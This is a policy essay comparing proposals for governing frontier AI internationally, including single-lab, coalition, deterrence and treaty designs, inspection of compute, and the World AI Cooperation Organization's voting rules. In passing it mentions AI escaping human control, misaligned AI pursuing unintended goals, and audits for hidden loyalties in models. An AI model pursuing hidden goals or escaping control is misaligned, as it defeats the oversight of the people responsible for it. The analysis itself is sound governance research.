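### One developer or ten: a worked example

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, whatever the others do. The chance that all n developers avoid causing one is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^n. That is 2% for one developer and about 18% for ten.

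Suppose a sole holder also has a chance q of abusing its position, and that abuse is as bad as a disaster. The probability that things go well is then 0.98 × (1 − q) with one holder and 0.98^10 with ten. These are equal when q = 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%, so ten holders are preferable only if abuse is likelier than that.

| Number of developers | Chance of at least one disaster | Value of q above which a sole holder is worse |
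|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 32% |

A sole holder of frontier AI compares better with many developers than with a few. If the realistic alternative is three developers, a 5% chance of abuse is enough to make the sole holder the worse choice. If the alternative is ten developers, the threshold is 17%. The result also depends on how bad abuse would be. If a permanent dictatorship is twice as bad as the disaster, the threshold for ten developers falls to about 8%.

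Several of the assumptions are false:

- **Independence.** Developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each developer's 2% comes from a flaw they all share, the risk with ten developers falls to about 10% and the tipping point to about 9%. This favours many holders.
- **Equal care.** One reckless developer matters a lot. If nine developers have a 2% risk and the tenth has a 10% risk, the total rises to 25% and the tipping point to 23%. This favours few holders, provided that the reckless developer is not the one that gets the monopoly.
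- **No effect of racing.** If competition doubles each developer's risk to 4%, the total for ten is about 34% and the tipping point is 32%. This favours a sole holder, but only if it is alone in the world. An American monopoly could still race against a Chinese one.

The example also counts developers when it might be better to count dangerous experiments. A monopoly that trained ten risky models one after another could run the same 18% risk as ten companies that trained one each. And the example assumes that nobody abuses power when there are ten developers. If there is a 5% chance that somebody does, the tipping point rises to about 21%.

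Nobody has measured the 2% or q. Most of the dispute about the right number of holders comes from different guesses about q and about how much racing raises the risk.

### A single international laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one international laboratory the sole legal right to develop advanced AI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Governments that signed the treaty would require cloud companies to block all other training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and would check each other's enforcement. Narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans, would stay legal everywhere.

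The laboratory would be isolated from the internet. It would vet its scientists, forbid them to disclose its secrets and bar them from similar work after they left. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, then slowly expand their abilities. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations per training run. Meta reported using nearly forty times as many, about 3.8 × 10^25, to train Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it released in 2024. A treaty could not recall copies of that model. Under the proposal, the limit would also fall as developers learn to do more with less computation, so inspectors would have to watch more and smaller computers each year. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory.

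The proposals leave most political questions open. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, lets "world leaders and AI experts" decide when further development is safe and calls this democratic oversight. But the MAGIC proposal has no voting rules and no procedure for dismissing the people in charge. Voters can remove their own president, but not another country's president or the laboratory's director.

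Members would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Any country could join, although security rules might keep most members' scientists out of the most sensitive research. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. For a small state without a frontier developer, a claim on the results might still make joining worthwhile.

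MAGIC would combine both kinds of concentrated control, because the body that held the technology would also be central to the treaty that denied it to everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a joint project would let developers spend more on safety without fear of rivals overtaking them, but warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI progress speeds up so much that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. Members would need the power to dismiss the project's leaders before that happened, because they might not be able to enforce a dismissal afterwards.

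Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty. Its author tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable.

### A lead for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls this an "entente strategy", a name taken from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. The democracies would secure their chip supply, expand quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to more and more countries in exchange for support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same deal and stop competing. Amodei likened the offer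 to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

The coalition's governments would decide, and only their own voters could replace them. What people elsewhere received would depend on their government's politics. Vietnam, a one-party state that has signed the WAICO agreement, could presumably receive the benefits only if it supported a strategy to promote democracy. To its government, that would look much like the "exclusive game" Li described.

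Amodei proposed more safeguards in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He still wants democracies to lead and regards the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat. But he ranks democratic governments second among those who might abuse powerful AI, and AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he worries that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button". These are real concessions to the case against concentration, but they depend on legal safeguards that he says are already weakening in some democracies.

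He also argues that a balance of power among rival states with powerful AI would not guarantee that ordinary people are free. Even if no state could conquer the others, each could still use its AI to repress its own population.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. The magazine Current Affairs objected that the strategy divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue more fully that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, openly seeking military superiority through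 AI could start the race that the coalition wants to win.

A large lead has one advantage for safety, because the leader can slow down without losing its lead. But the leader has to choose to slow down, and a coalition that had spent years telling its voters it must beat China would find a pause hard to defend.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a monopoly on frontier AI for any country. They expect rival powers to hold each other back through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to dominate others through AI could expect them to disable its project first. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the training process, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten other targets.

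This is plausible because large data centres are hard to protect. The authors estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long, and doing so would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they propose clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, data centres far from cities, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and "small pariah states".

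The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 102 if π is one half, but 910 if π is one tenth. Each side is safe as long as its weapons would probably survive an attack, so each can afford to wait.

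Waiting is dangerous in an AI race because a rival that succeeded would be too strong to retaliate against, and one that lost control of its AI would bring disaster on everyone. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would therefore attack a rival's system before it was finished. But each side would have to judge from spies' reports how close the other was, and an error could lead it to bomb a harmless data centre or act too late.

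In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as promising but limited. They think sabotage could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Under MAIM, the leaders of each great power would decide which foreign projects are intolerable. No court or council could overrule them, and only their own political systems could remove them. Other countries would gain if the standoff prevented a disaster or a conquest, but they would get no technology and no part in the decisions. Some would lose access to chips if the great powers judged them pariahs.

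### Several projects, with checks on each

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asked whether Western governments should merge their AI developers. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much if governments could regulate those companies. Its effect on racing with China is unclear, because pooling chips might lengthen the American lead but the merger might also prompt China to speed up. A single large project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target. The clearest effect would be to concentrate power, which is why Forethought's best guess was that a merger is "probably net bad".

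Forethought presented this as a rough note and stressed its uncertainty. The note puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, and acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone with a higher estimate could accept most of the note's reasoning and still choose a single project.

If there are several projects, rules are needed to stop one from pulling away from the rest. Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leading developer trains and uses its models, and a duty to sell cheap access to nearly its best ones. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective computation as its best. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and on this measure rivals could never fall more than about a factor of ten behind. The coups analysis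 adds audits for hidden loyalties and a rule that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. It also says that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

Security is the weak point of having several frontier developers. A thief needs to steal a dangerous model only once, and would choose the developer with the poorest defences. Forethought sees no reason why the US government couldn't protect several companies, but says that its authors are not experts on this.

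Cost may also reduce the number of developers, whatever governments prefer. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that ever larger data centres could make concentrated power the "default path". Forethought replies that rising costs need not leave only one company. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies could each pay the full training cost, split the market equally and still make a profit.

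Under this arrangement, company executives would make most decisions, within limits set by the government that regulates them. Owners can dismiss the executives, and voters can dismiss the government. Foreigners could do neither, but as customers they could switch suppliers, an option they would not have under MAGIC. That protection depends on where the suppliers are. The US government's order of June 2026 covered only Anthropic, but an order to every American developer would have left foreign users with Chinese models.

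## What an international AI body could be designed to do

The most extreme proposal is for an international body to run the world's only advanced AI laboratory. Most proposals would give it a much smaller role. In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* and grouped them under seven functions. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, combined similar functions into four imagined organisations.

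| Function | Existing example | Imagined AI organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Agreeing political norms | G7 | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part |
| Coordinating rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Inspecting and enforcing | International Atomic Energy Agency | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly |
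| Responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | None |
| Joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Sharing benefits and access | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

These were early sketches. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 add details such as how many chips an inspector would have to count and how a treaty would end. The functions could also be split among several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would govern AI.

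### Scientific consensus and norms

Every six or seven years, hundreds of scientists write an assessment of published climate research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Governments nominate the authors, comment on the drafts and then meet to approve the summary line by line. They can bargain over the wording, but a government that has accepted every line cannot easily dispute the science later. The panel aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

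The IPCC's reporting schedule would be too slow for AI. A panel that reported in 2020 and again in 2026 would have published nothing in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Evidence is also harder to get, because AI developers decide what outsiders learn about their models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. The IPCC could build on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, as the Institute for Law & AI's review notes, but AI researchers still disagree about basic questions such as how likely AI is to escape human control. The UN has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025, so this function is no longer only a proposal.

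Norms are shared expectations that no one can enforce directly. A small group of governments can agree on them quickly, while a large group takes longer and often settles for what its most reluctant member will accept. Norms can still gain force later. The Codex Alimentarius, a UN collection of food standards, is voluntary, but WTO rules treat it as a benchmark, so a country that bans imports meeting the standard may have to justify the ban. Technical standards for AI might gain force in the same way, and American and Chinese experts cooperate on them more readily than their governments do on ethics.

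### Common rules and the aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. Its council adopts safety standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. Governments write the standards into national law or notify ICAO where their own rules differ. ICAO audits each government to check whether it has adequate aviation laws, trained inspectors and a working licensing office. It can announce a "significant safety concern" about a country but has no power to ground aircraft.

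Other governments penalise countries that fall short of ICAO standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets them and can bar that country's airlines. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the standards. Members also help each other. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

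Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement, but the record is good enough to make ICAO an attractive model for an AI body.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because foreign AI models are harder to stop at the border than foreign planes. A country can refuse to let a plane land, but people can use a foreign model through a website or download it without any border check. Aviation regulators also learned what makes a plane safe by investigating crashes for decades, whereas AI regulators have no agreed test for whether a model is safe.

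### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues adapted the aviation system to AI in a scheme they call jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

1. The leading AI states set up national regulators and help other governments to do the same.
2. A new International AI Organization develops minimum standards with them. For example, a government might have to license training runs above 10^24 operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
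3. The organisation examines each country's laws and checks that its regulator can enforce them. It then certifies the country, or refuses to.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries AI chips.
5. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law to be certified.

Treaties are often poorly enforced because punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, and each government would rather leave it to others. Under the stricter version, the ban is already law, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing it. However, the arrangement could collapse if one large market left.

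The scheme would also protect trade secrets, because each country's regulator would inspect its own companies, with no need for foreign inspectors. A small country without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The Financial Action Task Force is a precedent in finance. It rates countries on their measures against money laundering and publishes lists of those whose measures are weak. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering.

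A ban on products made with non-members' AI would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can inspect a shipment of dishwashers but cannot tell which model wrote their software. The ban also depends on which countries join. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban products made with American AI, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Many governments would probably drop the ban rather than give up those products.

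### Inspection and the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations to bombs. Each government declares its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors visit on a schedule or at short notice, measure the material, and install cameras and seals. In countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of rules from 1997, they can also take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can start a special inspection if routine ones do not provide enough information. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force.

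Countries that gave up nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI agency built on the same pattern would inspect everyone except the United States and China, where companies train nearly all frontier models. Both countries also have a veto in the Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that states with vetoes can shield their allies as well as themselves.

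The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is mixed even against weaker states. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme that the agency uncovered only in 1991, partly with help from intelligence services and whistleblowers. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The Additional Protocol came forty years after the agency's founding.

AI inspectors could also leak what they learned. Some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and the danger would be greater with AI because a training method, unlike a reactor, can be memorised and carried away.

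### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has written the most detailed plan for inspecting AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

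The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Existing models would stay legal, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

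Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and into methods that make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. According to the proposal, this is feasible because perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

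The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. They would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto the technical body. Other countries would obey the same rules without a vote, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. Countries that stayed out could not get AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

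This would be a strong central authority controlled by the two countries that already hold most of the capability. It would also affect people who never train a model. A university running Kimi K3 on three servers would have 24 H200s, exceeding the limit of 16, and would have to put them in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, could leak sensitive information and could help authoritarian governments. They think an uncontrolled race would be worse on that last point, since it might leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. They also say governments do not yet have the will to sign the treaty, and propose starting with transparency measures.

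Another problem is how such a treaty should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys eight existing agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, and finds that none includes conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. It recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months, so this notice period would give members time to respond if an outsider started one.

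### What inspectors would have to see

A treaty would ideally ban only dangerous models, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes checking instead that nobody is using AI chips for very large training runs. Inspectors would first rule out machines that are too weak, such as home computers, and then check what the others are doing.

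*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes AI hardware as chips mounted on circuit boards in servers, which are grouped into clusters inside data centres. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, because few companies make them, and find large data centres from their size and electricity use. Inside a data centre, they would need to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, and how many operations a training run had used.

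Small sites are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, inspectors would depend on the national police, sales records and informers, and a cheating government would not help them.

According to the paper's calculations, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, on optimistic assumptions about how efficiently they run. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours. The treaty would therefore fail if a government could hide even one medium-sized data centre for a few days.

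Chips that reported their own use would make inspection easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several plans that rely on this, including one by Belfield that combines an agency like the IAEA with a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It finds that the plans need technology that does not yet exist at the required standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules. Until this technology is ready, inspectors would need regular physical access to the machines.

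### How algorithmic progress weakens a compute limit

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount is fairly stable because it depends on physics. But the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling as developers find better methods. The MIRI draft estimates that reaching a given level of ability takes about a third as many operations each year as it did the year before.

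If the limit stays at 10^24 operations and training methods improve threefold a year, then after t years the largest legal training run could achieve what would take 10^24 × 3^t operations today. That is three times the limit after one year and 27 times after three. A run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval under the treaty, would match a 10^24 run today after about 4.2 years, or about 2.6 years if methods improve sixfold a year.

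If inspectors kept lowering the limits to match this progress, as under the MAGIC proposal, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would have to shrink by two thirds each year, to about five chips after one year and one after two and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven.

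This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation. Banning research is much more intrusive than banning large data centres, and much harder to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm. A limit on training also doesn't cover the improvement some models show when they get more computing time to answer each question.

A compute limit alone would gain time, probably a few years. That might still make it worth having, especially if members used those years to build better inspection tools.

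### Emergencies

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union waited about two days before announcing it, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed a treaty on early notification, which requires a country to warn others of an accident that might send radiation across their borders.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) applies this idea to AI. The conference is based in Beijing, and scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. They propose a UN platform that would assess risks, set standards and share warnings. In a crisis, it would coordinate governments' efforts to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze payments. The UN General Assembly would give the platform its mandate, and members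 could gradually accept binding duties through treaties.

Outsiders may not be able to detect an AI accident as they can detect radiation drifting from a nuclear one. A stolen model looks like any other file, and a company may be the only one to know that its system has behaved dangerously. A duty to report therefore needs penalties for failing to report, or protection for employees who do. Even without the power to halt anything, a warning system could help members repair vulnerable software before an attack.

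### A shared laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few would build alone. Its member states contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results, and its founding convention excludes military work.

A "CERN for AI" would face competition that CERN does not. No company builds giant particle colliders for profit, but private investors put more than 100 times CERN's annual budget into American AI in 2025. Openness would also be a problem, because people could misuse published methods for building a powerful model.

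Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would have a narrower purpose, which is to study how to prevent accidents and misuse. It would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. Companies would have to grant that access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. But it would not have to build a frontier model, so it could achieve a lot on a modest budget.

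### Sharing benefits and access

Gavi pools money from governments and private donors to buy vaccines for poorer countries. The Frontier AI Collaborative would do something similar with AI, buying access to models or developing its own. A vaccine protects anyone who gets it, but a clinic needs electricity, an internet connection and trained staff to get much use from a model. Users can also choose to do harm with a model.

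The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is another precedent. It holds uranium for members whose normal supplier cuts them off for political reasons. An AI version could keep chips and open-weight models ready for a country that lost access to a foreign AI service. The reserve would need constant replacement, though, because AI models go out of date within months, while uranium keeps for decades.

Shared technology can also be offered to countries in return for accepting rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries help with peaceful nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's review describes a similar argument by Stafford and Trager that countries with little chance of winning an AI race might agree to stay out of it in return for a share of the leader's technology. The leader would have to keep its promise to share after its rivals had stopped competing.

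### A dangerous model from outside

Suppose a company in a country that has joined no AI agreement buys 20,000 H100-equivalents. It trains a model that can break into power grid control systems, and it plans to publish the weights. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about two months at the efficiency assumed in the MIRI calculation.

| Design | Who would learn of it | Who could act | With what power |
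|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The panel's experts, probably after publication | No one | A public warning |
| Norm-setting forum | Members, from news or intelligence | Member governments | Condemnation and diplomatic pressure |
| ICAO-style audits | Auditors would have no access | Member governments | Their own national restrictions |
| Jurisdictional certification | The organisation would know only that the country was uncertified | Members' trade officials | Bans on chip sales and imports |
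| IAEA-style agency | The agency, if a member shared intelligence | UN Security Council | Sanctions or force, unless a permanent member vetoed them |
| MIRI's draft treaty | American and Chinese intelligence, from chip sales and power use | Treaty members | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Emergency platform | Any member that detected the model | Member governments | Alerts, software repairs, frozen payments |
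| Shared laboratory | Its researchers, once they could test the model | No one | Advice on defences |
| Benefit-sharing fund | Probably no one | The fund's donors | An offer of technology in return for restraint |

An exclusive laboratory such as MAGIC would add little here, because its members could stop only their own cloud companies from training the model.

Most of these measures would come too late. When the IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the Security Council took fifteen months to impose its first sanctions, but the company needs two months. Cutting off chip sales would not affect the 20,000 chips the company already has, and once it published the weights, nobody could recall them. Trade bans might still persuade the next country to regulate its companies.

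No AI body in the table could stop the company on its own. Any action would have to come from governments, the Security Council or the fund's donors. An international body has no authority over a country that has not joined, except through the Security Council. The United States or China could sabotage the data centre today without a treaty. A treaty would mainly make them more likely to notice the project in time and agree on what to do.

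The location of the chips matters more than the company's nationality. If the company rented them from a data centre in a member country, that country's government could switch them off in an afternoon. If the company instead owned a quarter as many chips, it would need about eight months but might never be noticed.

### Which functions need the leading AI states

An international body can start scientific assessment without the United States or China as members. It needs independent experts, who can examine open-weight models without permission but would know less about closed ones. Other countries can also agree on norms for how their own ministries use AI, run training courses, pay for translation into neglected languages and warn each other about attacks. These functions reach poorer countries soonest but only modestly address the concentration of AI capability.

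Certification depends more on the participation of large markets than on that of AI companies. The European Union, India and Japan could start it together if they were willing to do without some American or Chinese products. Sharing the best closed models or advanced chips would require the consent of the governments and companies that control them, whether or not those governments joined the body.

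An international body could halt dangerous training runs and inspect frontier laboratories only if the United States and China both took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Tracking chips would also require help from the places that make the chips and the equipment used to manufacture them, above all Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

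A body that included China but not the United States could inspect Chinese laboratories if the Chinese government agreed, and could give its members secure access to Chinese models, but it would have no right to enter American laboratories.

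## The World AI Cooperation Organization: powers, voting, money and members

WAICO's founding agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties. The organization could not inspect even a laboratory in China, which is a member. Of the designs researchers have imagined, it most resembles a benefit-sharing fund with a standards committee, although it does not yet have a budget.

### From a statement of principles to a treaty

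Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the US tightened its chip rules. The statement opposed exclusive groupings that hold back other countries' AI, and it supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two principles in that statement: respect for national sovereignty when AI crosses borders, and the idea that AI should be a global public good.

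When Li proposed the organisation in July 2025, the Chinese government also published a 13-point Action Plan covering subjects from data centres and open-source software to technical standards and energy use. Xi promoted the organisation to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November. In June 2026, Beijing was stepping up its preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing on 16 July came ten days short of a year after Li's speech, which is quick for a treaty.

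WAICO was founded quickly partly because China set it up outside the UN. The 2023 statement had described an institution that would grow out of UN talks, where the US and the EU would have argued over the terms. WAICO's founding text expresses support for the UN, but the organization is legally separate from it, so China could draft an agreement, invite the governments it expected to agree and open the text for signature.

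Two days after the signing, András Hárs, who teaches international law in Budapest, complained in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that only the invited governments had a copy of the agreement. The Digital Watch Observatory, a digital policy archive run from Geneva, has since posted it.

### Purposes and functions (Articles 2 and 3)

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has published a commentary on the main articles. Under Article 2, WAICO is to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and jointly address its risks.

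Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. This makes it easier for a country such as Brazil to join a body that includes Russia, and it keeps the Chinese and Russian armed forces' use of AI off the agenda. The limit will be hard to maintain for general-purpose models, because a model that sorts a ministry's letters can also sort intercepted messages, and WAICO has no means of checking how members use AI.

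Article 3 also lists six functions:

- matching supply and demand among the members
- cooperating on capacity building
- aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint research and open-source development
- promoting global governance of AI in step with the UN's work
- working with other international organisations

The first of these is unusual for a treaty body. If Kenya's agriculture ministry wanted software that recognises crop diseases from photographs, WAICO could publicise the request, find a supplier in another member country and help the two sides agree terms. This would help a ministry that doesn't know the market. It would also help the supplier, which would usually be Chinese because no other member has an AI industry of comparable size.

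None of the six functions is to inspect, license, forbid or punish. WAICO could not stop a training run, recall a model or fine a company. It also has no tribunal to settle disputes between members, since its only organs are a Council and a Secretariat.

Magliveras thinks it could nevertheless produce binding rules, perhaps as principles and guidelines that need no further treaty. That seems doubtful, because an international organisation can bind its members only where they have agreed to it, and a function of aligning rules and standards suggests persuasion. Alignment can still have effects. If twenty members wrote the same standard into their procurement rules, a company would have to meet it to sell to those governments.

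### The Council and the Secretariat (Articles 5 and 6)

All members sit on the Council, which makes the decisions. It meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, taking fair regional representation into account. It can also set up subsidiary bodies. The Secretariat in Shanghai carries out what the Council decides.

As Magliveras notes, the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, so the Council will presumably settle them in its rules of procedure. The Council also has to write the financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. States that are members at the first meeting will therefore shape the organisation more than those that join later.

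According to SESEC, the Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so Japan, for example, could attend. SESEC mentions no similar role for companies, universities or campaign groups, so they apparently could not be observers.

### How the Council votes (Article 7)

The Council can make decisions only when at least two thirds of the members attend. Members first seek consensus, meaning a text to which nobody objects. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

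With n members, the quorum is 2n/3, rounded up. If only that many attend, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of them, again rounded up. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20.) With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and a decision needs 18 votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
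|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The table assumes that everyone present votes yes or no. Under the usual reading of "present and voting", a member that abstains counts toward the quorum but not toward the majority. If 26 of 38 members attended and 12 abstained, 10 of the remaining 14 votes would be enough.

Small members would therefore lose influence by missing meetings. A proposal needs 26 votes when all 38 members attend, but only 18, less than half the membership, when just enough members attend for a quorum. A government with no embassy staff to spare in Shanghai might miss the meetings that set its dues. Members could also block decisions by staying away together, since 13 absences would leave the Council without a quorum.

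WAICO can start with three members. If only two attend, either can block a decision by voting against it. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision, but this is true only if the other member abstains. If all three attend, any two can outvote the third, even if the third is China.

### China's vote and China's weight

Formally, China has one vote in the Council of 38, or 2.6% of the total, the same as Lesotho. If the search for consensus failed, China could neither pass nor veto a proposal alone. To block one at a full meeting, it would need 12 other members to vote with it. Russia, Belarus, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia and the four Central Asian members would provide nine of those 12 if they all voted with China.

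The other 37 could also outvote China if 26 of them agreed. That seems very unlikely on anything Beijing cared about, for reasons that have little to do with Article 7.

As host, China supplies the premises, issues visas to delegates and is the easiest place to recruit staff. It is also the only member that has both developers near the frontier and a sizeable AI chip industry, so a plan to share models or computing time would in practice mean sharing China's. If the Council voted for free access to the next version of Kimi, its developer, Moonshot, and the Chinese government would still have to provide it.

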